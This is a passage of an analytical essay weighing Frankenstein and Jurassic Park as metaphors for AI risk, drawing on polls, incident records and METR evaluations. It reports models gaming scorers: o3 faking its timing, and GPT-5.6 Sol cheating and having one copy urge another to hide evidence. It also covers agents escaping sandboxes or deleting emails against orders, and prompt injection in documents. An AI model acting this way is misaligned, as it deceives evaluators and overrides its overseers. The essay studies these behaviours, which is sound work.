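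Vicsek and Pinter have good evidence that the students used films to express their ideas, but this doesn't show that films caused their fears. Asking people to imagine a terrible future with robots also strongly encourages them to think of films. The sample was small, young and well educated, and the researchers don't claim that it represents Hungary.

The later group relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. These were different students, so some of the change could come from who took part, but it makes sense that people with first-hand experience need fewer fictional examples. A few students thought the new tools made science fiction look more plausible.

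The timing of the rise in American concern also suggests that experience or news mattered more than old films. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025. The jump came less than a year after ChatGPT was released and almost forty years after *The Terminator*. Old films might still have shaped how people reacted to ChatGPT, but they can't explain why concern rose that year.

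Polls published in 2025 show that people worry about many things at once. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults that August, 77% were concerned that people could use AI to cause political chaos, and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently. A Pew report published in April found that 66% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. About four in ten Americans also told YouGov that summer that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

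The wording differs too much between polls for a fair ranking, but the public is clearly still aware of present and near-term harms. All of these polls predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed people's minds.

### Do doom stories crowd out present harms?

Critics who make this charge assume that attention is limited. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks to humanity, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter distracted people with imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a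 few hands.

Vicsek and Pinter think the films add to the problem. Their students vividly imagined an uprising in the distant future but had much less to say about algorithmic bias or misinformation, especially before ChatGPT. Psychologists have found that people are less motivated to act on dangers that seem far away. A public that thinks of AI risk as a robot war in 2150 might therefore do little to prevent either an uprising or algorithmic bias.

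Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether fear of an AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did.

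These experiments are the best evidence on the question, because they were large and controlled what people read. They count strongly against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which do have limited time. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings a year on AI and spends four on rogue machines, six are left for everything else, however worried its members are about bias. Short online experiments also can't show what years of headlines would do, and the participants read headlines rather than watching films.

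Institutions have sometimes moved from talking about monsters to asking practical questions, as the Cambridge review board, the European Parliament and Josh Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing did. Critics could answer that committees that never discussed present harms would leave fewer records, so those cases would be harder to find.

Anyone who says people fear the wrong things is also assuming that someone knows which fears are right. Researchers can count lawsuits, false arrests and other recorded failures, but those counts are little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. People who worry about both kinds of harm may be responding sensibly to the evidence.

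### Does a film comparison make a warning easier to dismiss?

The stories may also make people less afraid of AI. Someone who hears that an AI system might resist its operators may think of Skynet, remember that Skynet is made up, and stop listening. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. A few of their students had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI. The British sociologist Jenny Kitzinger similarly found, in her work on biotechnology, that most people didn't take science-fiction films as a simple guide to the future.

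James Lewis and the critics of the campaign against killer robots have argued this way. But they already opposed the regulations under discussion, so the films may have given them a good line without changing their minds.

A proper test would give two groups the same warning, one with a film comparison and one without, and then ask how seriously they took it. The existing experiments only come close to this. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, menacing film characters appear to have strengthened the threatening description, and in the other, the name "killer robots" made no difference to opposition to the weapons. If film associations made warnings look silly, the characters should have weakened the description and the name should have reduced opposition. However, both teams measured support for a technology, and a person can oppose a technology without believing that it is likely to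 cause a disaster.

A resemblance to fiction can also count against a machine. The robotic dogs that the New York Police Department acquired from Boston Dynamics reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which very similar machines hunt people. Members of the City Council pointed out the likeness when they condemned the purchase. The contract ended in April 2021. People also had more ordinary objections, including the cost and the prospect of police surveillance, so the episode may only have given them a quick way to explain what they disliked.

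## What does the Frankenstein comparison hide about how AI systems fail?

In the stock version of *Frankenstein*, one maker creates one creature, which has a will of its own, is visibly a monster and starts doing harm once it is loose. Documented AI failures rarely look like this. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 cases added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI. They include invented court cases, cloned voices and a chatbot that allegedly discouraged a man from seeking medical care. Many are still unproven allegations, so they are better evidence of the kinds of failure people report than of what happened in each case.

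### The same fault in every copy

Shelley's creature is the only one of its kind, and Victor destroys the companion that might have led to more creatures like it. A company that offers a language model to the public runs many copies at once, all with the same internal numbers, so they all share the same faults.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting replies in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

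The company explained the next week that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer adds the two scores, the flattering answer gets the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3, and training makes flattery more likely.

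The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a small change in scoring reached more people in a weekend than Victor's creature could have met in a lifetime.

Withdrawing the update did not end the complaints. Atherton's list includes an allegation that GPT-4o discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism in July 2025, and another that it reinforced a Californian man's delusions in March, a month before the update. The tendency may therefore be older and more general than the update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey written for governments by an international group of experts, describes an experiment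 in which people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

Copies of a model also make poor checks on one another. If two independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of mistake 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewers are copies of one model that overlook the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these correlated failures and notes that there is still little evidence of them in systems already in use.

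### Several makers, and some strangers

Victor works alone and in secret, so readers know whom to blame for the creature's existence. An AI system can cause harm that no single person chose, such as bias. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* describes a tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them reportedly from men. A program that learns to pick applicants like the earlier ones tends to mark down whatever was rare among them, and this one marked down résumés containing the word "women's", according to press reports. It could learn to prefer men from the records without anyone instructing it to.

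A more recent case on Atherton's list concerns Meta, whose AI-assisted process for choosing layoffs in May 2026 allegedly picked a disproportionate number of employees on legally protected leave. This could happen if a system compares people's recent output, because someone who has been away for four months will look unproductive even if the system has no information about leave. The allegation doesn't establish that Meta's process worked like this. But if it did, responsibility would fall on whoever supplied the software, whoever chose the records and the managers who approved the list, and looking for a single Victor Frankenstein to blame would probably excuse the others.

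Sometimes the person who causes the harm has no connection with the system. In May 2026 someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate Galileu, an AI system they expected to read it. The same month, a user of the social network X reportedly wrote a message in Morse code that caused a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens.

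Prompt injection exploits the loop that runs an AI agent. When an agent opens a document, its text becomes part of the record that the model receives at the next step. That record then contains both the user's request and a stranger's sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the model to do something else. Developers train the model to follow instructions, and nothing in the record guarantees that it will treat the stranger's sentence only as text to read. Developers use labels and filters to make the model less likely to follow such instructions, but they cannot control what strangers write.

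The person who wrote the message in Morse code stood to gain $200,000, while the trading bot had no motive to turn on its owner. Someone with Frankenstein in mind might miss this by asking why the machine did it.

### A trained objective in place of a grievance

Shelley's creature kills because people have rejected him, and he explains this at length. Reward hacking can look like similar defiance. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, describes what happened when METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The model's program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

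METR found such shortcuts in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program. On one task they appeared in every run. METR had also paid people to attempt the tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had done anything comparable.

The habit probably comes from training, where an attempt that fools the automatic scorer earns a high reward. METR points out that o3 received no reward during METR's own tests. The model was repeating behaviour that had presumably been rewarded earlier.

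One result is harder to reconcile with the idea of a simple machine. When METR's staff showed o3 its own plan for the fast program and asked whether it matched what the user intended, o3 said no ten times out of ten. Wiener's monkey's paw granted the literal wish, apparently without regard to what the couple meant. But o3 could state what the user meant and still took the shortcut. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference, and it took shortcuts in 14 of 20 attempts even when the task was described as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

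Frankenstein's creature and an AI system that takes shortcuts call for different remedies. Decent treatment might have stopped the creature's murders, because he had a grievance that someone could answer. METR suggests that when developers find a shortcut, they should repair the scoring program so that it no longer rewards the shortcut. It also suggests being wary of simply punishing the model, which may teach it to take shortcuts that are harder to spot. A defender of the story could still reasonably argue that the danger is similar, because a system that goes against its user's known wishes has a will of its own in any sense that matters to the user.

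In June 2026, reward hacking ruined METR's attempt to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

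METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted work designed to reveal hidden tests in some attempts, and in another task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model in the same set-up, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

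Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. The table shows the three ways of scoring these attempts alongside METR's real estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Time horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
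| Count it as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | Under 20 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 of 6 (50%) | About 20 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 20 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. That may underrate the model, which might have passed some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success overrates it, since finding the answers is a different skill from doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper end of the range is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

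METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, based partly on other test scores OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

### Mistakes that look like good work

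Almost everyone who sees Shelley's creature runs away or attacks him. A blind old man, who has only the creature's words to go by, finds him worth helping. People who read a language model's answers are in the blind man's position, since a false answer can be as fluent as a true one.

Courts have repeatedly encountered AI errors in legal filings. In 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, reportedly cited non-existent legal authorities in two extradition appeals. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. Outside the courts, the accounting firm KPMG allegedly included invented citations and inaccurate case studies in a report on AI agents.

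Researchers call such inventions hallucinations or confabulations. When a lawyer asks for a precedent that supports an argument, the model builds its answer one probable word fragment at a time, as it always does. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume, an abbreviation and a page number, and that pattern appears very often in the model's training text. The relevant case may appear there once or never. The model can therefore reproduce the pattern easily but has little to indicate which names and numbers belong in it, so it can produce a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist. Unless the developer has connected the model to a legal database, no step in the process checks the citation.

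Training can make the problem worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that developers train or select using such tests will tend to guess.

Connecting an AI system to real documents reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. Westlaw CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, reportedly generated false quotations in an American criminal case on Atherton's list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that hallucinations have generally become less common, but cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

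People who expect a visible monster could also draw the wrong conclusion from good behaviour. METR learned that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour, and that in one incident a copy of it had tried to instruct another copy to hide the evidence. Taken alone, this is the finding that most suggests a cunning creature. METR was partly reassured, though, because the behaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the model might merely have learned to avoid detection.

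### Harm without an escape

Much of the harm AI does involves a system working as its makers intended, for someone who wants to hurt people. A criminal can impersonate a man's daughter with only a short recording of her, perhaps from a video she has posted. Software copies her voice, and the criminal types what it should say and plays it to the father over the phone. Callers reportedly used this method in a $13,000 extortion scam in Washington in March 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. An elderly person in Ontario reportedly lost nearly $1 million to a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister.

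Confining the software more securely wouldn't have protected these victims, because the criminals had ordinary access to it. The developer could refuse certain requests or check who its customers are, and banks could question unusual payments. These measures all target the people who use the system.

AI systems can also fail in ordinary use, with no criminal involved. In April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi reportedly drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away. The taxi was doing its normal job on a public road, with permission, and nobody had lost the ability to switch it off.

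The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from a passive kind that involves no escape, in which people rely on AI so much for important decisions that they no longer have real control. Samuel Butler made essentially the same distinction in 1863, when he expected people to surrender to machines gradually, for the sake of convenience.

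### How much recorded harm resembles the plot?

Atherton sorted the 148 new records into ten groups.

| Group | Records | Share | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 18% | A fake video of a company's chief executive |
| Political influence | 25 | 17% | Invented interviews with voters in Kosovo |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 19 | 13% | A US State Department map that mislabelled every African country it labelled |
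| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% | A delivery robot that crashed into a glass bus shelter |
| Sexual images | 12 | 8% | Fake nude pictures of school pupils |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% | A poster falsely announcing an actor's death |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 | 7% | Alleged help in planning a shooting |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% | The attack on Hugging Face |
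| Decisions by public bodies and institutions | 8 | 5% | A wrongful arrest after a false face match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3% | Software that allegedly helped petrol stations raise prices together |

Judging by their titles, three of the 148 records (2%) resemble an escape story. One is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In another, an Anthropic model reportedly used public websites during a test to post details of how to break out of a sandbox. In the third, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails while the employee was telling it to stop. Counting every record in the agents group would raise the share to 7%, but that group also includes cases where criminals used AI in their own attacks or outsiders tricked somebody else's agent. Another record involves a wolf that escaped in the South Korean city of Daejeon, where an AI-generated fake picture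 misled the people searching for it.

Human wrongdoing also appears to be the largest category in other counts. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the records in the same database, attributes 35% of them to malicious actors and 22% to failures and limitations of AI systems. For 2025 alone, the share for malicious actors was 57%. Only 2% of the records concerned systems still in development. TechRound, a British technology site, reported a separate analysis of 346 incidents from 2025, in which 179 involved fake audio, video or images and 132 involved fraud.

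These counts all draw on the AI Incident Database, so they are not independent, and they depend on what journalists report and what the database's editors look for. Fifteen of the 148 records concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Removing all fifteen would leave three escape-like records out of 133, which is still about 2%. The database probably misses many incidents that are never reported in English, and the AI Incident Database (2026) describes its coverage as a fraction of what happens.

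Some kinds of harm are also much easier to find than others. An invented precedent is likely to be found because the other side's lawyers look it up, and the judge's criticism becomes a public document. Nobody may ever check an invented reference in an internal company report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so the table probably undercounts fraud, its largest group. Escape-like events may be missing too, since they can happen inside AI companies, which decide how much to disclose. Atherton notes that several cases involving agents in late July came too late for his list.

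A larger collection doesn't solve these problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that had gathered about 19,000 AI incidents and hazards from the news by November 2026. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to get more attention. The falling share could mean that AI is becoming safer, or only that journalists are writing more about investment and new products.

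The counts also give every record equal weight, whether it is the attack on Hugging Face or a graduation ceremony in Arizona at which an AI system skipped some students' names. Probably about 2% of recorded incidents resemble the plot, and almost certainly fewer than 10% do. These figures cover only what has gone wrong so far. A similar count of accidents at nuclear power stations in 1985 would not have included Chernobyl, which happened in 1986.

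### What the comparison's defenders can answer

Few of the researchers who warn about advanced AI expect it to turn on its makers like Frankenstein's monster. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a review of the arguments for policymakers, Amnon Eden (2016) found that almost all the careful writers on superintelligence rejected the idea of a robot uprising. They feared that a powerful system, indifferent to people, might harm them because they were in the way of some other goal. Eden complained that critics kept attacking film plots and attributing them to researchers who had taken pains to disown them.

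The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that a severe loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report does not list hatred or consciousness among these conditions. The tendency could come from a badly chosen goal or from learning the wrong lesson in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

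This reply clears the researchers of the charge but does little to defend the comparison, because anyone who makes it is in effect agreeing that the stock story is wrong. Researchers also make the story harder to avoid by using words such as "cheating" and "deception". METR defines cheating by what the model does, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception by its effects on other people's beliefs, but newspaper readers seldom see these definitions.

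Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI, doubted that the novel offered any real parallel. In Alphr's *Frankenstein, AI and humanity’s love of fearing technology*, published in 2018 for the book's bicentenary, she pointed out that Shelley is vague about Victor's aims and methods, and that few people in AI say they are trying to create life. She also compared how the creature learns with how AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned. The creature learns slowly, by living near people and listening to them. AlphaGo had played several million games against itself, while Lee had played about 5,000 in his life. Singler thought the novel was more useful as a guide to how people express their fears about new technology.

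Her argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now. She used AlphaGo to show that AI developers often were not trying to make something humanlike, but the best-known systems since then hold conversations and learn from human writing. Shelley's creature also learns from books, and he takes *Paradise Lost* for true history, a familiar mistake for something that has learned about the world by reading. Her point about scale still holds, since the creature had only three books and a laboratory journal to read.

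In *Artificial Stupidity*, the literary scholar Michael Falk (2020) reads Frankenstein's creature as the first modern superintelligence, who learns to read within months and outwits everyone who tries to stop him. Falk blames the novel for "Frankenstein Syndrome", his name for a fascination with machines cleverer than people that hides the danger from machines with poor judgement. He borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between lacking the concepts needed to make sense of a situation, which learning will fix, and having the concepts but misapplying them, which more knowledge only gives a person more opportunities to do.

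Falk's example is GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition program that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories very accurately. It had no category for "none of these", so it confidently gave an absurd answer to any picture outside those categories. A language model that invents a legal precedent makes a similar mistake, because it applies what it learned about how citations look to a question about which cases exist.

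Falk was right, in the literal sense, that a system like GoogLeNet would never rebel against its masters. But he treated superintelligence and stupidity as competing worries, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face suggest that a system can be clever enough to break into another company's computers and have poor enough judgement to do it for the sake of a test.

Falk also found an older story that fits some of the failures better. In Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, a knight called Artegall has an iron servant, Talus, who punishes lawbreakers and never disobeys. Talus has no sense of mercy and needs constant supervision, but Artegall tires of supervising him and finds it easier to send him to do unpleasant work alone. By the end, Talus is roaming a whole kingdom unsupervised. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without looking up the cases makes a similar mistake on a smaller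 scale.

Artegall's neglect resembles Victor's, and the best defence of the *Frankenstein* comparison is that the records often describe makers who walk away from what they have made. Kathryn Harkup, who wrote a book on the science behind the novel, told Alphr that Victor assumes his creature will love and obey him, and is shocked when it doesn't. OpenAI showed some of the same optimism when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, although it withdrew the update within days, whereas Victor never manages to undo his work. The theme of neglect explains less well how the harm happens. In the novel, neglect makes the creature lonely and bitter, which leads it to murder. When nobody checks a hiring program or a chatbot, it keeps making the same mistake for every applicant and every user.

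## What does the Jurassic Park comparison get right, and what does it hide?

*Jurassic Park* is a better guide than *Frankenstein* to how an organisation loses track of what it has made. Nobody on the island wants the animals loose, not even Nedry, who turns off the fences only because they share a system with the door locks. Bugs, shortcuts and bad luck cause most of the damage. The sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents of this kind six years before Crichton's novel came out. But the island is a poor model of the AI business, because AI companies make money by releasing their systems.

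### The park as a system accident

Any part of a system can fail, including its design, its equipment and the people who run it, so engineers add alarms and backups. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* defines a system accident as one in which two or more failures, perhaps quite small, combine in a way that nobody anticipated. They get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.

Perrow thinks two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is complex interactions, where parts affect each other in ways that are hard to foresee or observe. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has complex interactions, but an assembly line doesn't. The other is tight coupling, where there is little slack, so one failure quickly causes the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear power station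 is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, including a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made matters worse. Over half of the reactor's core melted.

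Hammond's park is complex. In Crichton's novel, the chief engineer, John Arnold, can run it alone from the control room, and the computer can feed and water the animals for 48 hours without supervision. The system's bug list has more than 130 items. It automatically tests the animals' dung, finds the same parasite in every sample although no animal has it, and puts medicine in their food. If the handlers throw the medicine away, they set off an alarm they cannot stop.

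Hammond is also in a hurry. The park is due to open the following September, and his scientists have sped up the animals' growth because, he says, "We have investors to consider." InGen refuses to pay Nedry for his extra work and writes to his other clients, implying that he is unreliable. Liptak, in *Cautionary Tale*, reads the novel mainly as a warning about companies that cut corners like this to please investors.

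On the night of the disaster, a supply ship leaves early to escape the storm because Hammond would not pay for a barrier to protect the dock. The visitors spot young velociraptors on board, but their car radios are dead and Nedry has tied up the telephone lines, so nobody can call the ship back. Robert Muldoon, the game warden, blames the storm for the loss of contact. Nedry then drives off in the garage's last petrol-powered Jeep, in which Muldoon has just stowed a rocket launcher. When Muldoon goes to fetch the visitors, he finds both gone. Nedry expected to be back at his desk within minutes to put everything right, but he gets lost in the rain and a dinosaur kills him.

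Perrow might not accept the park's collapse as a true system accident. In the purest case, he writes, there is no commercial pressure and nobody does anything seriously wrong. He excludes the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak in India because people there made large, avoidable mistakes. Hammond's park has a thief and an owner who ignores warnings. But Perrow adds that commercial pressure produces more small failures, which have more chances to combine.

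The breeding of the dinosaurs fits his definition better. One group of scientists patched the animals' DNA with frog DNA, and a programmer gave the staff a quick way to count the animals. Neither decision would have done much harm alone. Without the frog DNA the animals would not have bred, and with a full count the staff would have noticed the first hatchlings.

### The program that counted to 238

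According to Jurassic-Pedia's *Computer Tally (C/N)*, the computer counts the animals every fifteen minutes, using motion sensors that cover 92% of the park's land. To save time, the operator can enter the number of animals he expects, and the program stops when it has found that many. Arnold has always entered 238, so the program reports 238 even if there are more animals, and a lower number only if there are fewer.

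The mathematician Ian Malcolm asks him to search for 239, and the program finds 239. Then Malcolm asks for 300.

| Species | Expected | Found when searching for 238 | Found when searching for 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velociraptors | 8 | 8 | 37 |
| Procompsognathids (small scavengers) | 49 | 49 | 65 |
| Othnielia | 16 | 16 | 23 |
| Maiasaurs | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Hypsilophodontids | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Ten other species | 111 | 111 | 111 |
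| Total | 238 | 238 | 292 |

LitCharts gives the final total as 283, but that is a number the screen shows on its way up to 292.

Malcolm had earlier asked whether anyone had tested the count. In the exchange quoted in LitCharts' *Dr. Ian Malcolm Quotes in Jurassic Park*, Arnold replies that a few animals have died and that the computer raised the alarm each time. Those deaths tested only whether the program could detect a missing animal, and by the time of the visit it could no longer do that reliably. If it stopped counting at eight velociraptors, as the printout suggests, 29 of the 37 could have left the island without setting off an alarm.

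Arnold also believed the computer couldn't be wrong, because it compared two separate ways of tracking the animals. Malcolm got him to confirm that both relied on the same motion sensors. Vivek Wadhwa's complaint that the park's makers overrated their safeguards fits Arnold well.

The staff had other clues. The scientists had released the small scavengers in three batches, six months apart, so a graph of their heights should have had three humps. It had one smooth hump, as it would if the animals were of every age, and Arnold showed it to the visitors as a sign of a healthy population. The island's rats had also disappeared, probably because the young dinosaurs were eating them, and nobody had investigated why.

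### A chatbot that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, got past the company's checks in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes checks that measured the model's mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could stop a launch were mostly about harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but there was no launch test for it.

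The trial with users included measures such as how often they pressed the thumbs-up button, which was also one of the rewards in training. The trial therefore partly measured the approval that the model had learned to win, so the two checks were no more independent than Arnold's two counts.

Perrow's idea of small failures combining fits this case too. OpenAI had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change looked beneficial by itself. The company initially thought the changes together may have tipped the model into flattery.

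One difference is that OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over those testers. OpenAI was also less tightly coupled than the park, because it could go back to the previous version of the model. Doing so took about 24 hours, partly because the company went slowly to avoid causing new problems.

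The test for flattery that OpenAI promised to add is like asking Arnold's program to find 239 animals. It will catch the failure people now know about but may miss the next one. Asking for 300 was a better test because it didn't depend on knowing how many extra animals there were. AI testers have no such simple method, because no single search covers every way a model might misbehave. The closest they can get is probably to let experienced people use the model without a checklist and take their doubts seriously. OpenAI said it would give such testers' judgment more weight, and admitted that its tests would never catch everything.

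Extra tests can also add risk. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that each added safeguard makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. A developer with a hundred automated tests, for example, may be more inclined to ignore the one human tester who thinks something is wrong.

### Animals in a place and files on a computer

A velociraptor is either inside its fence or outside it, but a language model can be in many places at once because it is a file that can be copied. The file contains the model's internal numbers, which developers call its weights. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a large memory stick. A thief can copy it, leave the original in place, and make another copy in minutes.

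The closest thing in the novel to a model's weights is the frozen embryos that Nedry steals. He takes two of each species from a freezer in less than two minutes and hides them in a shaving-cream can with enough coolant for 36 hours. His buyers would still have to hatch and raise the animals. Someone who steals a large model also needs expensive computers to run it, but the model is already trained.

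In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anybody to download. Meta could ask websites to take the file down, but neither Meta nor anyone else could find and delete every copy that strangers had saved on their own computers. In Crichton's novel, by contrast, the authorities can destroy the island's animals.

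Companies also publish weights on purpose. Outside researchers can then study a model closely, and a hospital can run one without sending its patients' records to another company. However, a developer who later finds a dangerous fault can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update only because the model ran on servers the company controlled.

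*Warum der 35 Jahre alte Roman Jurassic Park perfekt zum KI-Hype passt* (2025), an article in the German magazine 1E9, reads the dinosaurs as an allegory of generative AI. It makes a good case for the business parallels, such as rival companies, impatient investors and weak regulation. It also describes the invention as something its makers let loose on humanity for the prospect of billions in revenue. That is a fair criticism of AI companies, but Hammond plans to keep the animals on the island and have the customers come to them. The dinosaurs leave only because his plan fails, whereas an AI company whose plans succeed may have its model in millions of homes.

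Most of the harm therefore comes from systems that are still inside the fence. The people GPT-4o flattered were using the product as OpenAI intended, and most of the scams and errors in the AI Incident Database also involved systems that had not escaped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI acknowledged that even good qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects.

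Crichton does include a failure of this kind, though people who compare AI to his story seldom mention it. The park's stegosaurs fall ill about every six weeks inside their own enclosure, so a higher fence would not help. The vet suspects a poisonous lilac, but he watches the animals on video, checks their droppings, and finds that they never eat the bushes. A visiting botanist, Ellie Sattler, works out that they pick up fallen lilac berries along with the small stones they swallow to help them digest, which the vet had not considered.

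### "Life finds a way"

Malcolm's best-known line, in both the novel and the film, is "life finds a way". He means that living things have always spread past barriers. People who apply the line to AI suggest that a model has a similar drive and will eventually escape.

The comparison suggests that AI would spread by breeding, as the dinosaurs do, which doesn't fit how developers make language models. Animals have offspring that differ from one another, and those that survive best leave more offspring. People copy a language model, the copies are identical, and the developer decides which version to keep. Training does favour some behaviours, which is how reward hacking arises, but developers can change the reward, whereas Hammond's staff can't change the velociraptors' appetite. An AI system that could copy itself, alter the copies and pay for its own computers would be a much closer match.

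Malcolm bases the second suggestion partly on chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which tiny differences grow until nobody can predict what will happen. He compares the park to the weather, which can't be forecast far ahead. But unpredictable weather still has limits. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular Costa Rican beach a year from today, but we can be confident there won't be a blizzard. Chaos theory might explain why Hammond's staff couldn't foresee how things would go wrong, but it doesn't prove that the animals were bound to escape.

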